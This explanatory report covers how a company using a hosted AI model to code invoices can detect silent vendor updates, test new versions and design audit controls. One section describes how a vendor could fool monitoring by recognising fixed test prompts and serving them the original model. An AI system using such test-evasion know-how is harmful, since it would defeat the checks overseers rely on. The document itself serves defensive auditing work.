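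Border inputs may be hard to use on the newest models. The method works best at temperature zero, a setting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are withdrawing. At higher temperatures, more prompts get mixed answers, but those prompts are less sensitive to changes. The method also requires access to the first token the model writes, so it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints where the API hid the model's reasoning.

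### Fingerprints from ordinary replies

Other methods work at normal settings and use only the text of short replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, more than the invoice company's 500 invoices a day. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies get similar lists. Together the lists form a fingerprint of the endpoint, and a permutation test compares each new fingerprint with the first.

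If the company tested daily and treated every p-value below 0.05 as an alarm, it would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints and declares a change only when the total passes a set level. After declaring a change, it uses the latest fingerprint as the new reference.

In controlled trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues swapped the model for one from another family, upgraded the model, changed the serving software and reduced the precision of the weights. The next hourly fingerprint revealed each change. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

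A field test of Stability Monitor compared several providers that served Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, but at the provider DeepInfra almost every fingerprint counted as a change. In December, Stability Monitor flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The system also logs changes and stable periods, and an auditor could use that log.

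The best evidence on current closed models comes from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The method is to ask a model to choose at random from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models have favourites, which differ from one model to another. The researchers built the method to check resellers against the official service, but a customer could also use it to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

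Each check collects 50 replies to each of five prompts. The method clearly separated all 16 models tested from one another, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A check on GPT-6 Sol cost $0.035, so daily checks would cost about $13 a year, plus $0.69 for the reference replies.

Complete swaps are easier to detect than the subtler updates a vendor might make under the same name. Miao and colleagues also changed settings without changing the model, for example by adding a neutral system prompt. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, checks missed each of these minor changes at least 69% of the time, while checks on GPT-6 Sol often caught them. The researchers treat such detections as a complication because the reseller is still serving the right model. These detections would be useful to the invoice company, since a new system prompt can change how the model codes invoices.

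### Can a vendor prove what it ran?

All these methods infer a change from replies. A vendor could instead give direct evidence of what it runs, called attestation. The simplest kind uses signed receipts attached to API replies, as in the *AEX* design. The receipts show who signed a request and its reply, but *AEX* (2026) states that they don't prove which weights ran or that the vendor added no hidden prompt.

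Hardware attestation is stronger. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which outsiders can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the vendor published.

The Canadian AI company Cohere already sells a service of this kind. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, customers can confirm that a deployment runs exactly the code they expect before sending it any data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service's main purpose is to keep customers' data private, even from Cohere. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

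For this to be useful for financial controls, the certificate must cover the weights as well as the code, and the vendor must keep its old certificates. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how a server can compute a hash of secret weights and include it in the certificate without revealing the weights. Miller describes public logs that let an auditor check later what ran on a given day. Such a log would come close to the report of compilation dates that auditors use for ordinary software. It would also record every harmless rebuild, so someone would still have to find out which entries had changed any answers.

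Hardware attestation depends on the vendor's cooperation and on trust in the chip maker. It also ties the vendor to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). A cryptographic proof also needs the vendor's cooperation, but not trust in a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a vendor commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it.

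The obstacle is cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If prices rose in proportion, the invoice company's $500 a year would become at least $35,000. Song also points out that FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, which can differ from the output of the version on the vendor's live servers. Song's own prototype works with the live version, but it took seven and a half minutes to prove one response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At its default settings, it accepts responses in which nearly half of the computation is wrong, so it is better suited to catching a swapped model than to catching a small adjustment.

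### If the vendor recognises the test

A vendor could easily recognise a test that sends a lone "x" every hour. A dishonest vendor could answer known test prompts with the original model and send everything else to a cheaper one. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) explains that any audit limited to a fixed public list of prompts can fail in this way. The vendor would risk being caught, because its answers to other prompts could reveal the switch.

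The best defence is to test with new prompts that resemble normal work. *AgentProv* (2026) reports an experiment in which a substitute model learned to imitate the original on known test prompts, but failed on new ones. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping one public set of prompts, which anyone can rerun, and one private set that changes regularly. If a vendor had tuned its model to the public set, only the private set would reveal a change. But every new prompt needs reference replies from before the change, so the customer would have to collect replies to a large stock of prompts in advance and use a few of them each month.

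Deception is a smaller worry for the invoice company than routing. In the documented cases, vendors changed models openly, accidentally or without much thought for API customers, and none is known to have disguised a change from testers. Routing can mislead a test even when the vendor is honest, so the company should send its test prompts from the same account and region as its invoices, with the same settings. Even then, a pass has limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass doesn't certify faithful service beyond the samples used.

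### What an alarm means for the invoices

Some alarms will have nothing to do with the accounts. In the logprob study, one endpoint's tokens appeared to change while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. Parasail's new hardware may not have affected any customer's work either. None of the field studies measured whether customers' tasks went better or worse after an alarm.

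Whether a test catches a harmful change depends largely on which part of the system the vendor altered. New weights tend to affect everything a model does. Gao and colleagues gave a model extra training on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed too. Even a prompt unrelated to accounting, such as "x", can therefore reveal new weights.

Other layers affect only some requests. A stricter safety filter might block a pesticide maker's invoice but pass every test prompt. Text prompts would not have revealed OpenAI's September 2026 repair of its image-encoding bug, because they contain no images. Rare faults are also hard to catch. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a customer who sent one test prompt an hour would have had one misrouted about every five days. At the same rate, the invoice company would have had four invoices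 misrouted every working day.

A year without alarms therefore doesn't meet the PCAOB's condition for benchmarking, which requires the auditor to verify that the control has not changed. An alarm is more useful because it gives a date. If the replies shifted on 3 June, the auditor can sample invoices from before and after that day separately. The company can also find out how the change affected its coding if it has invoices whose correct accounts it already knows.

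## How should a new model version be tested before it is used?

The company should run the old and new versions on the same invoices, review every invoice whose outcome changed, and check each type of invoice separately, because overall accuracy can stay almost the same while the new version makes a cluster of new mistakes in one account. Showing that a new version is no worse takes far more invoices than a typical test contains.

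### Why ordinary regression tests don't fit

Programmers usually check a changed program with a regression suite, a fixed set of cases with known right answers that they rerun after every change. If any result is wrong, they assume the change broke something and hold the release. This works for the program with the $5,000 limit because a correct version always treats a $4,999 invoice the same way.

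*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) explains why the method breaks down for hosted models. The researchers had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, judge whether 1,000 comments from a commenting platform and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for sharing code, were toxic. They treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as an update and tried four prompts on each. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations. Those models are now obsolete, but the three difficulties the researchers identified still apply.

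A single new mistake doesn't make an update bad. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9% still broke at least one answer that had been right. A test suite that failed on any new mistake would reject nearly every update, including those that improve overall accuracy.

The effect of a model update also depends on the prompt. When OpenAI moved from its March 2023 model to its June 2023 model, accuracy on the platform comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A test result therefore applies only to the model version and prompt that were tested.

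Run-to-run variation adds false alarms. Updates can also harm cases where the model's answers were consistent, not only the borderline cases that vary anyway. In 63.8% of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found, the model had given the same answer in all 20 trial runs.

### What current practice checks instead

Testers now generally group similar cases in the suite into slices. According to *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), one failed case doesn't necessarily show a meaningful fault, and the overall score is too coarse to show what went wrong. A version fails if any slice scores below a threshold, such as the old version's score on the same slice. The invoice company could use one slice for each main ledger account and others for scanned invoices, credit notes and foreign suppliers.

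The toxicity study shows why this matters. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub set but suffered 90% of the regressions.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends keeping a frozen test suite and rerunning it automatically after any change to the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the search ranking, and after major changes to the documents the model searches. The tester compares the results with the old baseline by checking constraints rather than wording. In Zhou's example, an assistant for clinical research software must include the right range of days when it answers a question about the timing of a patient visit. The invoice model's reply must contain one account number, which must be on the company's list and match the account an accountant chose.

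In *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm Thoughtworks advises running the full test suite at least daily and after every change, and treating a move to a new model as a separate release. It also advises changing one thing at a time, so a company would test the new model with the existing prompt before trying a better one. If the company changed both at once and the results got worse, it wouldn't know which change to reverse.

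Their suggested alarm, which would flag a prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in seven days, is less suitable for accounting. If the invoice model's accuracy fell from 97% to 92%, staff would have 25 more wrong invoices a day, worth $50,000, before the alarm went off.

Rewriting the prompt can take up much of the notice period. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, reuse the original test cases when they switch models, and warn that adapting the prompts can take as much work as developing them did. They also propose using the regression cases as training data for software that improves prompts automatically. The suite would then no longer be a reliable test, because the prompts would have been tuned to pass it. The company should keep some invoices out of the tuning and run them only once, at the end.

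### Does an output that varies make a model unfit?

Some researchers have tried to keep the old standard of identical output by choosing models that meet it. In the best-known attempt, *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) of IBM tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing database queries, and summarising client information in a fixed format. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the percentage of identical outputs at temperature zero.

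| Model | Weights (billions) | Questions on reports | Database queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite 3 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | Over 40 | 56 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The result for GPT-OSS is two runs in 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. The gap between it and the two small models is far too wide to be due to chance. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude from this that models with 7 to 8 billion weights suit all regulated tasks, and they label the 120-billion-weight model "non-compliant".

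I don't think that conclusion follows. The study counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched, so "6140" and "Account 6140" would count as different even though both send the invoice to the same account. A model that always gave the same wrong account for pump repairs would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that they measured "repeatability, not correctness", and in the phrases they quote, financial regulators ask for consistent, traceable decisions and documented outcomes, not identical text.

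The link with size is also weak. The 70-billion-weight model was perfectly consistent on two of the three tasks, so the evidence against large models comes mainly from GPT-OSS. Engineers can remove the variation that the researchers suggest is inherent in very large models. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a 70-billion-weight Llama model give the same output whichever other requests shared its batch, which increased the delay per token by 4% to 17%. Also, 16 identical runs don't prove that a small model never varies, since the confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 80.6%.

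No independent team appears to have repeated the 120-billion-weight test. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured variation at different temperatures and found that the share of distinct replies could be as low as 9% at temperature zero and as high as 100% at 0.7. It doesn't settle whether model size is the cause.

The closest follow-ups come from one of the IBM researchers. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran the same small Qwen model eight times on each case of two new tasks that required it to look up information. The model made the same decision in all eight runs on all 50 compliance cases, but on only 47 of 50 data-quality cases. The paper also shows that such scores depend on the number of reruns. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of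 the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two newer hosted models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the steps they took to reach them, including the inputs and results of each lookup, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In a separate check, deleting the same steps from every record left the agreement score perfect. The paper concludes that "agreement alone cannot establish reliability", a sounder position than the 2025 labels.

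Consistency still helps the invoice company see changes more easily. But the company should choose a model by how many invoices it codes correctly, and count variation as one source of error.

### Five hundred invoices, two versions

Suppose the vendor announces a new snapshot, and the company runs both versions on 500 past invoices for which its accountants have already determined the correct accounts. The old version gets 485 right (97%) and the new one gets 480 right (96%).

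| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 473 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 8 |

The scores differ by five, but 19 outcomes changed. Twelve right answers became wrong and seven wrong answers became right.

The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's test. It ignores the 481 invoices on which both versions did equally well, since they say nothing about which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 19 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b new mistakes and c corrections, the statistic is

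(b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 7)² / (12 + 7) = 25 / 19 ≈ 1.3

The test statistic would need to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A fair coin tossed 19 times gives a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 about 36% of the time.

Approving the new version on that basis would be a mistake. A result that isn't significant means only that the test didn't detect a difference between the versions. The 95% range for the change in the error rate runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7 points. At $250 million of invoices a year, 2.7 points is nearly $7 million, which is more than the $5 million the company treats as material. If changes occurred in the same proportions, the company would need to test about 1,460 invoices to rule out a two-point rise.

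The 12 new mistakes could also matter if they all fall in one account. Suppose 25 of the 500 invoices are for annual software subscriptions. The old version recorded all 25 as prepayments, and the new one records 12 of them as immediate expenses. For that account alone, the statistic is 12² / 12 = 12, which is highly significant. If the versions were equally good at subscriptions, all 12 changes would go the same way only about once in 2,000 tests. Testing 20 accounts raises the chance of such a result in at least one of them, but only to about 1%.

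Over a year the company would receive about 6,250 such invoices and put 3,000 of them, worth $6 million, in the wrong account. If the subscriptions start evenly through the year, about half of that cost belongs to the next year, so expenses at year end would be about $3 million too high. The seven corrections wouldn't offset much of this if they were spread across other accounts.

### Which answers will flip?

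The company could save work if it could predict which invoices a new version would get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to make this kind of prediction in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They call a right answer that becomes wrong after an update a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that flip this way, which is 12 out of 485, or 2.5%, in the invoice example.

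Sheng and Lu studied updates to small open-weight models, all of which had raised average accuracy. But in each of five updates within a model family, the new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 programming exercises that the old version had solved. They also tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. Most of these signals require access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

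They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The old model got some of these requests wrong when the new one would have got them right, so only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. A company can do this only until the vendor retires the old version.

Running each invoice once can miss a real change or show one that is only run-to-run variation. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of a small Llama model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher. To separate real changes from run-to-run variation, Cacioli used a method from clinical psychology, dividing the change in each question's score by the variation expected from repeated runs. For this pair, a question counted as changed if its score moved by at least two answers in ten. The new version did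 reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, so the small overall gain came from much larger changes that mostly cancelled out.

Comparing one answer per question at temperature zero missed 42% of those changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Three runs per question would have been enough for a reliable score. These were small models on difficult exam questions, and a leading model coding routine invoices would probably change less. But three runs of 500 invoices cost about $6 at the prices assumed earlier, so the company may as well do them.

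### What a perfect score proves

A test with no mistakes still leaves some doubt about the error rate. Suppose the new version codes 300 out of 300 invoices correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99^300). So the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When a test has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

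| Invoices tested, no errors | Error rate could still be | Invoices a year at that rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,250 | $2.5 million |
| 500 | 0.6% | 750 | $1.5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 125 | $0.25 million |

The test puts much looser limits on the error rate for a single account. If the new version had coded all 25 software subscriptions correctly, its error rate on subscriptions could still have been as high as 11%. The company should therefore add invoices from the accounts where a mistake would do the most damage, even if those invoices are rare.

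Most of the work is the accountants' checking, which takes perhaps three minutes an invoice. The company can cut this sharply if both versions are available at once, because only the invoices they code differently affect the comparison. Zhou describes a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs alongside the existing process and staff record its output without acting on it. Over ten working days, the two versions would code 5,000 live invoices. If they disagreed as often as in the test, staff would have about 190 invoices to check, which would take nine and a half hours and measure the change in the error rate to within about half a percentage point. Staff shouldn't know which version gave which answer. The comparison shows only whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, and can't reveal mistakes that both make, so the company still needs the suite.

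### Keeping the suite current

Two accountants should code each invoice in the test suite without seeing the model's choice, then settle any disagreements. If the company took the answers from its ledger instead, it would be treating the old model's choices as correct, and every improvement would count as a mistake. Some invoices, like the one for the pump that could be a repair or equipment, may need a written rule before the accountants can code them.

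The correct answers in a test suite can also become outdated. When the company raises its equipment limit to $10,000, an invoice for a $7,000 machine belongs in a different account, and the suite's expected answer must change. The invoices in the suite can become outdated too. Once the company starts importing, the model could fail on customs bills without lowering its score if the suite contains none.

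It makes sense to split the test suite into a frozen part, which lets the company compare versions over several years, and a part drawn at random from recent invoices, which shows how the model does on current work. Badagi and colleagues recommend also adding every failure found in live use and confirming that the suite now catches it. These cases are harder than average, so the company should score them separately and not use them to estimate the yearly error rate.

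Counting invoices also gives a $200 bill the same weight as a $20,000 bill. Suppose the 12 invoices that went wrong total $60,000 and the seven that the new version corrected total $9,000. The net loss is then $51,000 out of $1 million, or 5.1% of the value, although it is only 1% of the invoices. Auditors often handle this with monetary-unit sampling, which picks dollars instead of invoices, so a $20,000 invoice is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $2,000 one. The company needs results by number and by value, because a result by value can depend on one or two large bills and small subscriptions would hardly appear in the sample.

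### When an AI marks the answers

An account number is easy to check, but some financial work produces text, such as an explanation of why travel costs rose. Companies often have a second model grade this text. Badagi and colleagues advise starting with fixed checks, such as whether every figure in the explanation matches the ledger, and using an AI grader only for what those checks don't cover.

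The grader may also be a hosted model that a vendor updates. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that scores can then change even though the answers stay the same. They compared graders of increasing size and successive releases from one vendor, and most moves to a larger or newer grader brought no reliable improvement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing one version of Mistral's Small model with the next changed 59% of the proposals in the grader's top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so it could barely tell good proposals from bad ones.

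*PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged grader agrees less with human standards when the cases change, much as the invoice test suite becomes outdated when the company starts importing.

When a company uses an AI to grade a model's answers and the scores fall, it has to find out whether the model or the grader changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by swapping the grader for a smaller model or giving it stricter instructions. A simple check is to keep a set of old answers that people have graded and have the AI grade them again before each test. The answers stay the same, so a change in their scores means the grader has changed.

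### Who approves the result

In the five-step change process, a manager who did not write the code approves it. For a model, Zhou recommends clearly assigning who designs, runs and reviews the tests, for example by separating developers, independent testers and subject experts. At the invoice company, an engineer could run the suite, but the financial controller should decide whether the result is good enough, because that depends on how many misplaced invoices are acceptable in the accounts.

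Zhou also wants organisations to set thresholds that trigger actions, such as blocking the release or asking for further review. The controller should write them down before seeing any results. For example, the controller might require that the range for the change in error rate exclude a two-point rise, that no account get significantly worse, and that someone explain every new mistake above $20,000. The new version in the example would fail the first two conditions. Without rules set in advance, a team approaching the old version's retirement date would be tempted to cite the McNemar result of 1.3 and approve the new version.

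Refusing the new version helps only until the vendor retires the old one. By then, the controller needs either a prompt that passes the tests or another way to handle the invoices that fail, such as sending subscription invoices to a clerk.

When the daily run shows an unannounced drop in performance, the vendor has already deployed the change and the company can't rerun the old version. The company therefore can't follow Badagi and colleagues' recommendation to block deployment until the team has restored the baseline. The controller instead has to decide whether to keep posting the model's answers while staff investigate.

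## Which control arrangements work, and what do they cost?

The invoice company would do best to pin a model snapshot, rerun its test suite every working day, apply fixed rules to every reply, and have an accountant code a small sample of invoices without seeing the model's choice. Together these would cost about $43,000 a year, almost all of it staff time, compared with roughly $312,000 for clerks who code everything by hand. Each measure misses errors that another can catch, so the company needs all four.

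### Keeping the model fixed

Pinning a model snapshot works best when the vendor gives long notice and the company moves to the next version well before the deadline. The company tests each new set of weights before using them to code live invoices, and the auditor gets a dated approval and test results for each version. Pinning fails when the vendor changes something other than the weights, such as a filter, because the company's records will show no change.

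Pinning a model version delays improvements. Pinned customers usually still get repairs to the vendor's servers, but they don't get better weights. If a new model would make one fewer mistake per hundred invoices and the company waits three months to adopt it, the company would misplace about 310 more invoices than it had to, worth $620,000. That is a good reason to start testing promptly. But an untested model might be worse on one important account, and the company at least knows how often its current model is wrong.

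The company has much more control if it runs an open-weight model itself. It holds the weights file, can record its hash, and controls the serving software, filters and settings, so every change can go through the five steps of ordinary change control. It could also make identical requests always get identical replies, because the slower processing this requires hardly matters at 500 invoices a day. The auditor would get a release log, compilation dates and an unchanged hash, which is close to what the PCAOB requires for benchmarking. However, the company also takes on the vendor's work. It has to keep the machine secure and running, and an engineer who updates the serving software without a ticket makes the same kind of unrecorded change that a vendor might.

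Renting an open-weight model from a host doesn't give this control. DigitalOcean, which hosts such models, emails customers only 14 days before it switches one off. A host can also swap the model, as Together AI did in January 2026. Customers can still download the same weights and run them elsewhere, which they can't do with a closed model. Renting a bare machine and installing the weights and software on it counts as running the model oneself, because the host has no reason to change either.

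### Following an alias and stopping on an alarm

A company that calls an alias gets each new model immediately and has no retirement date to plan for. It could pair the alias with continuous probes (test requests that show when the model's answers change) and a stop rule (a written condition that halts automatic posting without waiting for anyone to decide). The auditor would get a dated series of test results but no approval, because the new model would code live invoices before anyone had tested it. The company may also have no old version to return to.

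COSO recommends explicit triggers for reconfiguring a system or rolling it back. In its example, an expense-monitoring model is retrained if its monthly accuracy falls below a set level. A monthly check is too slow for the invoice company, which codes about 10,000 invoices a month.

The company could instead rerun its 500-invoice suite every morning. Each run uses about a million tokens and costs roughly $2 at OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol. The accountants have already settled the right answers, so nobody has to read the results on a normal day. Software counts how many invoices are assigned to a different account than usual. Suppose run-to-run variation changes four on an ordinary day, and the rule stops posting when the count reaches 12.

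If the differences are independent, an unchanged model would reach 12 on about one morning in 1,100, or about once in four years. A change as large as the one between the two versions in the 500-invoice test, which altered at least 19 answers, would trigger the rule on the first morning more than 95% of the time. A second condition could halt posting to a single account when four of its 25 test invoices change together. Borderline invoices tend to cluster in a few accounts, so the company should set both limits from its own reruns in January.

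The rule misses faults that affect few requests. A routing fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 would at first have affected only about four of the 500 test invoices each morning, too few to trigger a stop.

### Checking what comes out

A company can apply fixed rules without knowing whether the model has changed. Its own software can check that the reply is one permitted account number, that the invoice's lines add up to its total, and that no amount above a set limit posts without a clerk's approval. Because the rules are ordinary software, an auditor can benchmark them. A check against a list of permitted replies would have caught GPT-4's switch to a capital letter in June 2023 before it reached a ledger.

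If the model returns account 6150 instead of 6140 and both are on the list of valid accounts, a check against the list won't catch the error. Checking totals doesn't help either, because they still add up when an invoice is in the wrong account. A rule that limits each supplier to certain accounts can catch some of these errors. If a landlord's invoices can only be rent, the company doesn't need the model for them. COSO advises companies to ask whether simpler automation would be more reliable before they use generative AI. If half of the invoices came from suppliers that always belong to one account, a lookup table could code 250 a day and halve the number of invoices exposed to silent updates.

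Some companies also use the model's confidence to decide which outputs a person reviews. In another COSO example, a reconciliation system posts a match only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold, and staff need approval from several people to change that threshold. Wrong matches that score above the threshold are still posted without review, so Ghani, in *AI content review is crucial*, recommends reviewing some of the high-confidence matches as well as the items on hold. A model update can also shift the scores, so a threshold that worked before the update may let different matches through afterward.

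Full human re-performance removes reliance on the model. A clerk codes every invoice and records the result, and the auditor tests the clerk's work like any other manual control. A silent update can then affect the accounts only if the clerk makes the same mistake. But this takes 25 staff hours a day, so a busy team is likely to drift from redoing the coding to glancing at the model's answer and clicking "approve". At 30 seconds an invoice, these quick approvals take about four hours a day, and they leave much the same records as full re-performance.

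### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Control arrangements often don't work. The closest evidence to the invoice company's case is a study of accounting software that classifies transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants who used the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner but tended to follow its suggestions even on uncertain transactions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the software had flagged as uncertain, while senior staff stepped in.

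Experiments with planted errors support the same conclusion. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 finance and human-resources managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the drafts averaged 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were right. Describing the AI as an employee made no difference overall, but it lowered the score by 16% among managers whose firms already list AI agents on organisation charts. This subgroup result comes from a preliminary paper and needs repeating. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager describes colleagues asking why "Kevin", their AI agent, had made a mistake. The invoice company should name a person, rather than an AI agent, as responsible for the control.

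When a second review was free, 98% of managers asked for one, but only 45% of the same managers did so when it could cost them money. A company that wants second reviews should therefore assign them automatically.

Reviewers can miss errors even with the answers in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a wrong mark, along with a list of which answers were correct. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair grade if the mark was labelled as an algorithm's. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. An accountant might also let a cautious-looking error stand, such as an annual subscription expensed at once, though this experiment didn't test that.

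The design of the review screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Approving an invoice should therefore take as many clicks as changing it.

In medicine, *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's finding that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in that comparison, but this probably doesn't account for the whole fourfold gap.

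Warning people about AI errors helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. Hiding the model's answer is probably better, because people can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers, not people, cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection but warning about it did not.

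Each day, the invoice company's accountant should therefore code 25 random invoices before the software reveals the model's choice. This takes 75 minutes. The company can measure how carefully clerks check rejected invoices by planting wrong codes, then removing any the clerks miss before the invoices post. If the clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors. *Counting the Bandages* notes that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones, so the true number may be higher than 50.

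### One year at the invoice company

Suppose the company uses these measures together and pins gpt-5-2025-08-07 in January 2026. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut that model down on 11 December.

| Event | Trigger | Test | Approver | Record | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: baseline | New financial year | Suite, rerun on ten mornings to measure ordinary variation | Financial controller | Results, prompt, settings, vendor's commitment on the snapshot | Clerks code by hand until sign-off |
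| March: prompt change | New ledger account for cloud-computing costs | Suite plus 30 invoices for the new account | Accounting manager who didn't write the prompt | Ticket with both prompts and the results | Previous prompt |
| June: retirement notice | OpenAI's email of 11 June | Search for every process that uses the snapshot | Controller, who sets the migration date | Notice, list of uses, plan | Current snapshot until 11 December |
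| August: parallel run | Date in the plan | Suite, then ten days of live invoices through both versions | Controller | Thresholds set in advance, disagreements, who settled them | Old snapshot |
| October: alarm | 23 of 500 suite answers change | Immediate rerun, then the suite on the old snapshot | The rule stops posting; the controller approves the restart | Alarm, affected invoices, corrections | Old snapshot if it passes, otherwise a holding account |

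The March change also alters some of the correct answers in the test suite, so the company has to update the suite the same day or the next morning's run will raise a false alarm. The company should keep its prompts and test results in its own systems, because OpenAI plans to shut down both its stored prompts and its evaluation tools on 30 November 2026.

In June, the plan depends on somebody reading the email. OpenAI also publishes a machine-readable shutdown date for each model, so a daily check can open the ticket automatically. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which helps find forgotten processes. A company that uses a model through another firm's product may also have to act. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation software that their workflows would fail unless they replaced two retiring Claude models.

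By August the company has to choose a replacement. OpenAI now recommends gpt-6.1-sol, but released it only on 29 September, which would have left 73 days to test and switch. The company instead tests a GPT-5.6 model. The first attempt fails on software subscriptions, so an engineer adds a rule about prepayments to the prompt, and the second attempt passes on invoices that nobody used for tuning. The controller signs on 28 August and the company switches on 1 September. Switching early may mean migrating again sooner, but the old snapshot still works for more than three months after the switch.

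That overlap is useful when a vendor's change causes errors. Suppose that on the afternoon of Wednesday 14 October the vendor changes the software that reads scanned invoices, and the error rate rises by one percentage point, as it did when the alias switched unnoticed. At six the next morning, 23 suite answers differ from usual, 17 of them on scans, and the rule halts invoice posting. The engineer reruns the suite and gets nearly the same result, then runs it on the old snapshot in case that uses the same faulty software. The old snapshot passes, the controller signs, and posting restarts on it before lunch.

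If the old snapshot had failed as well, the company could have posted new invoices to a holding account. It owes the supplier the same amount whichever expense account it uses, so it wouldn't have had to delay payments. Staff would have had to clear the holding account before closing the quarter.

The company then has to deal with the invoices the changed model has already coded. The last clean run was on the morning of 14 October, so everything posted since then is suspect. In autumn, its busy season, the company receives about 660 invoices each working day instead of the usual 500.

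| | Found by chance on 20 November | Found by the daily run |
|---|---|---|
| Time undetected | 37 days, 28 of them working days | Less than a day |
| Invoices to recheck, at 660 a working day | About 18,500 | About 660 |
| Extra errors expected, at one invoice in 100 | About 185, worth $370,000 | About 7, worth $13,000 |
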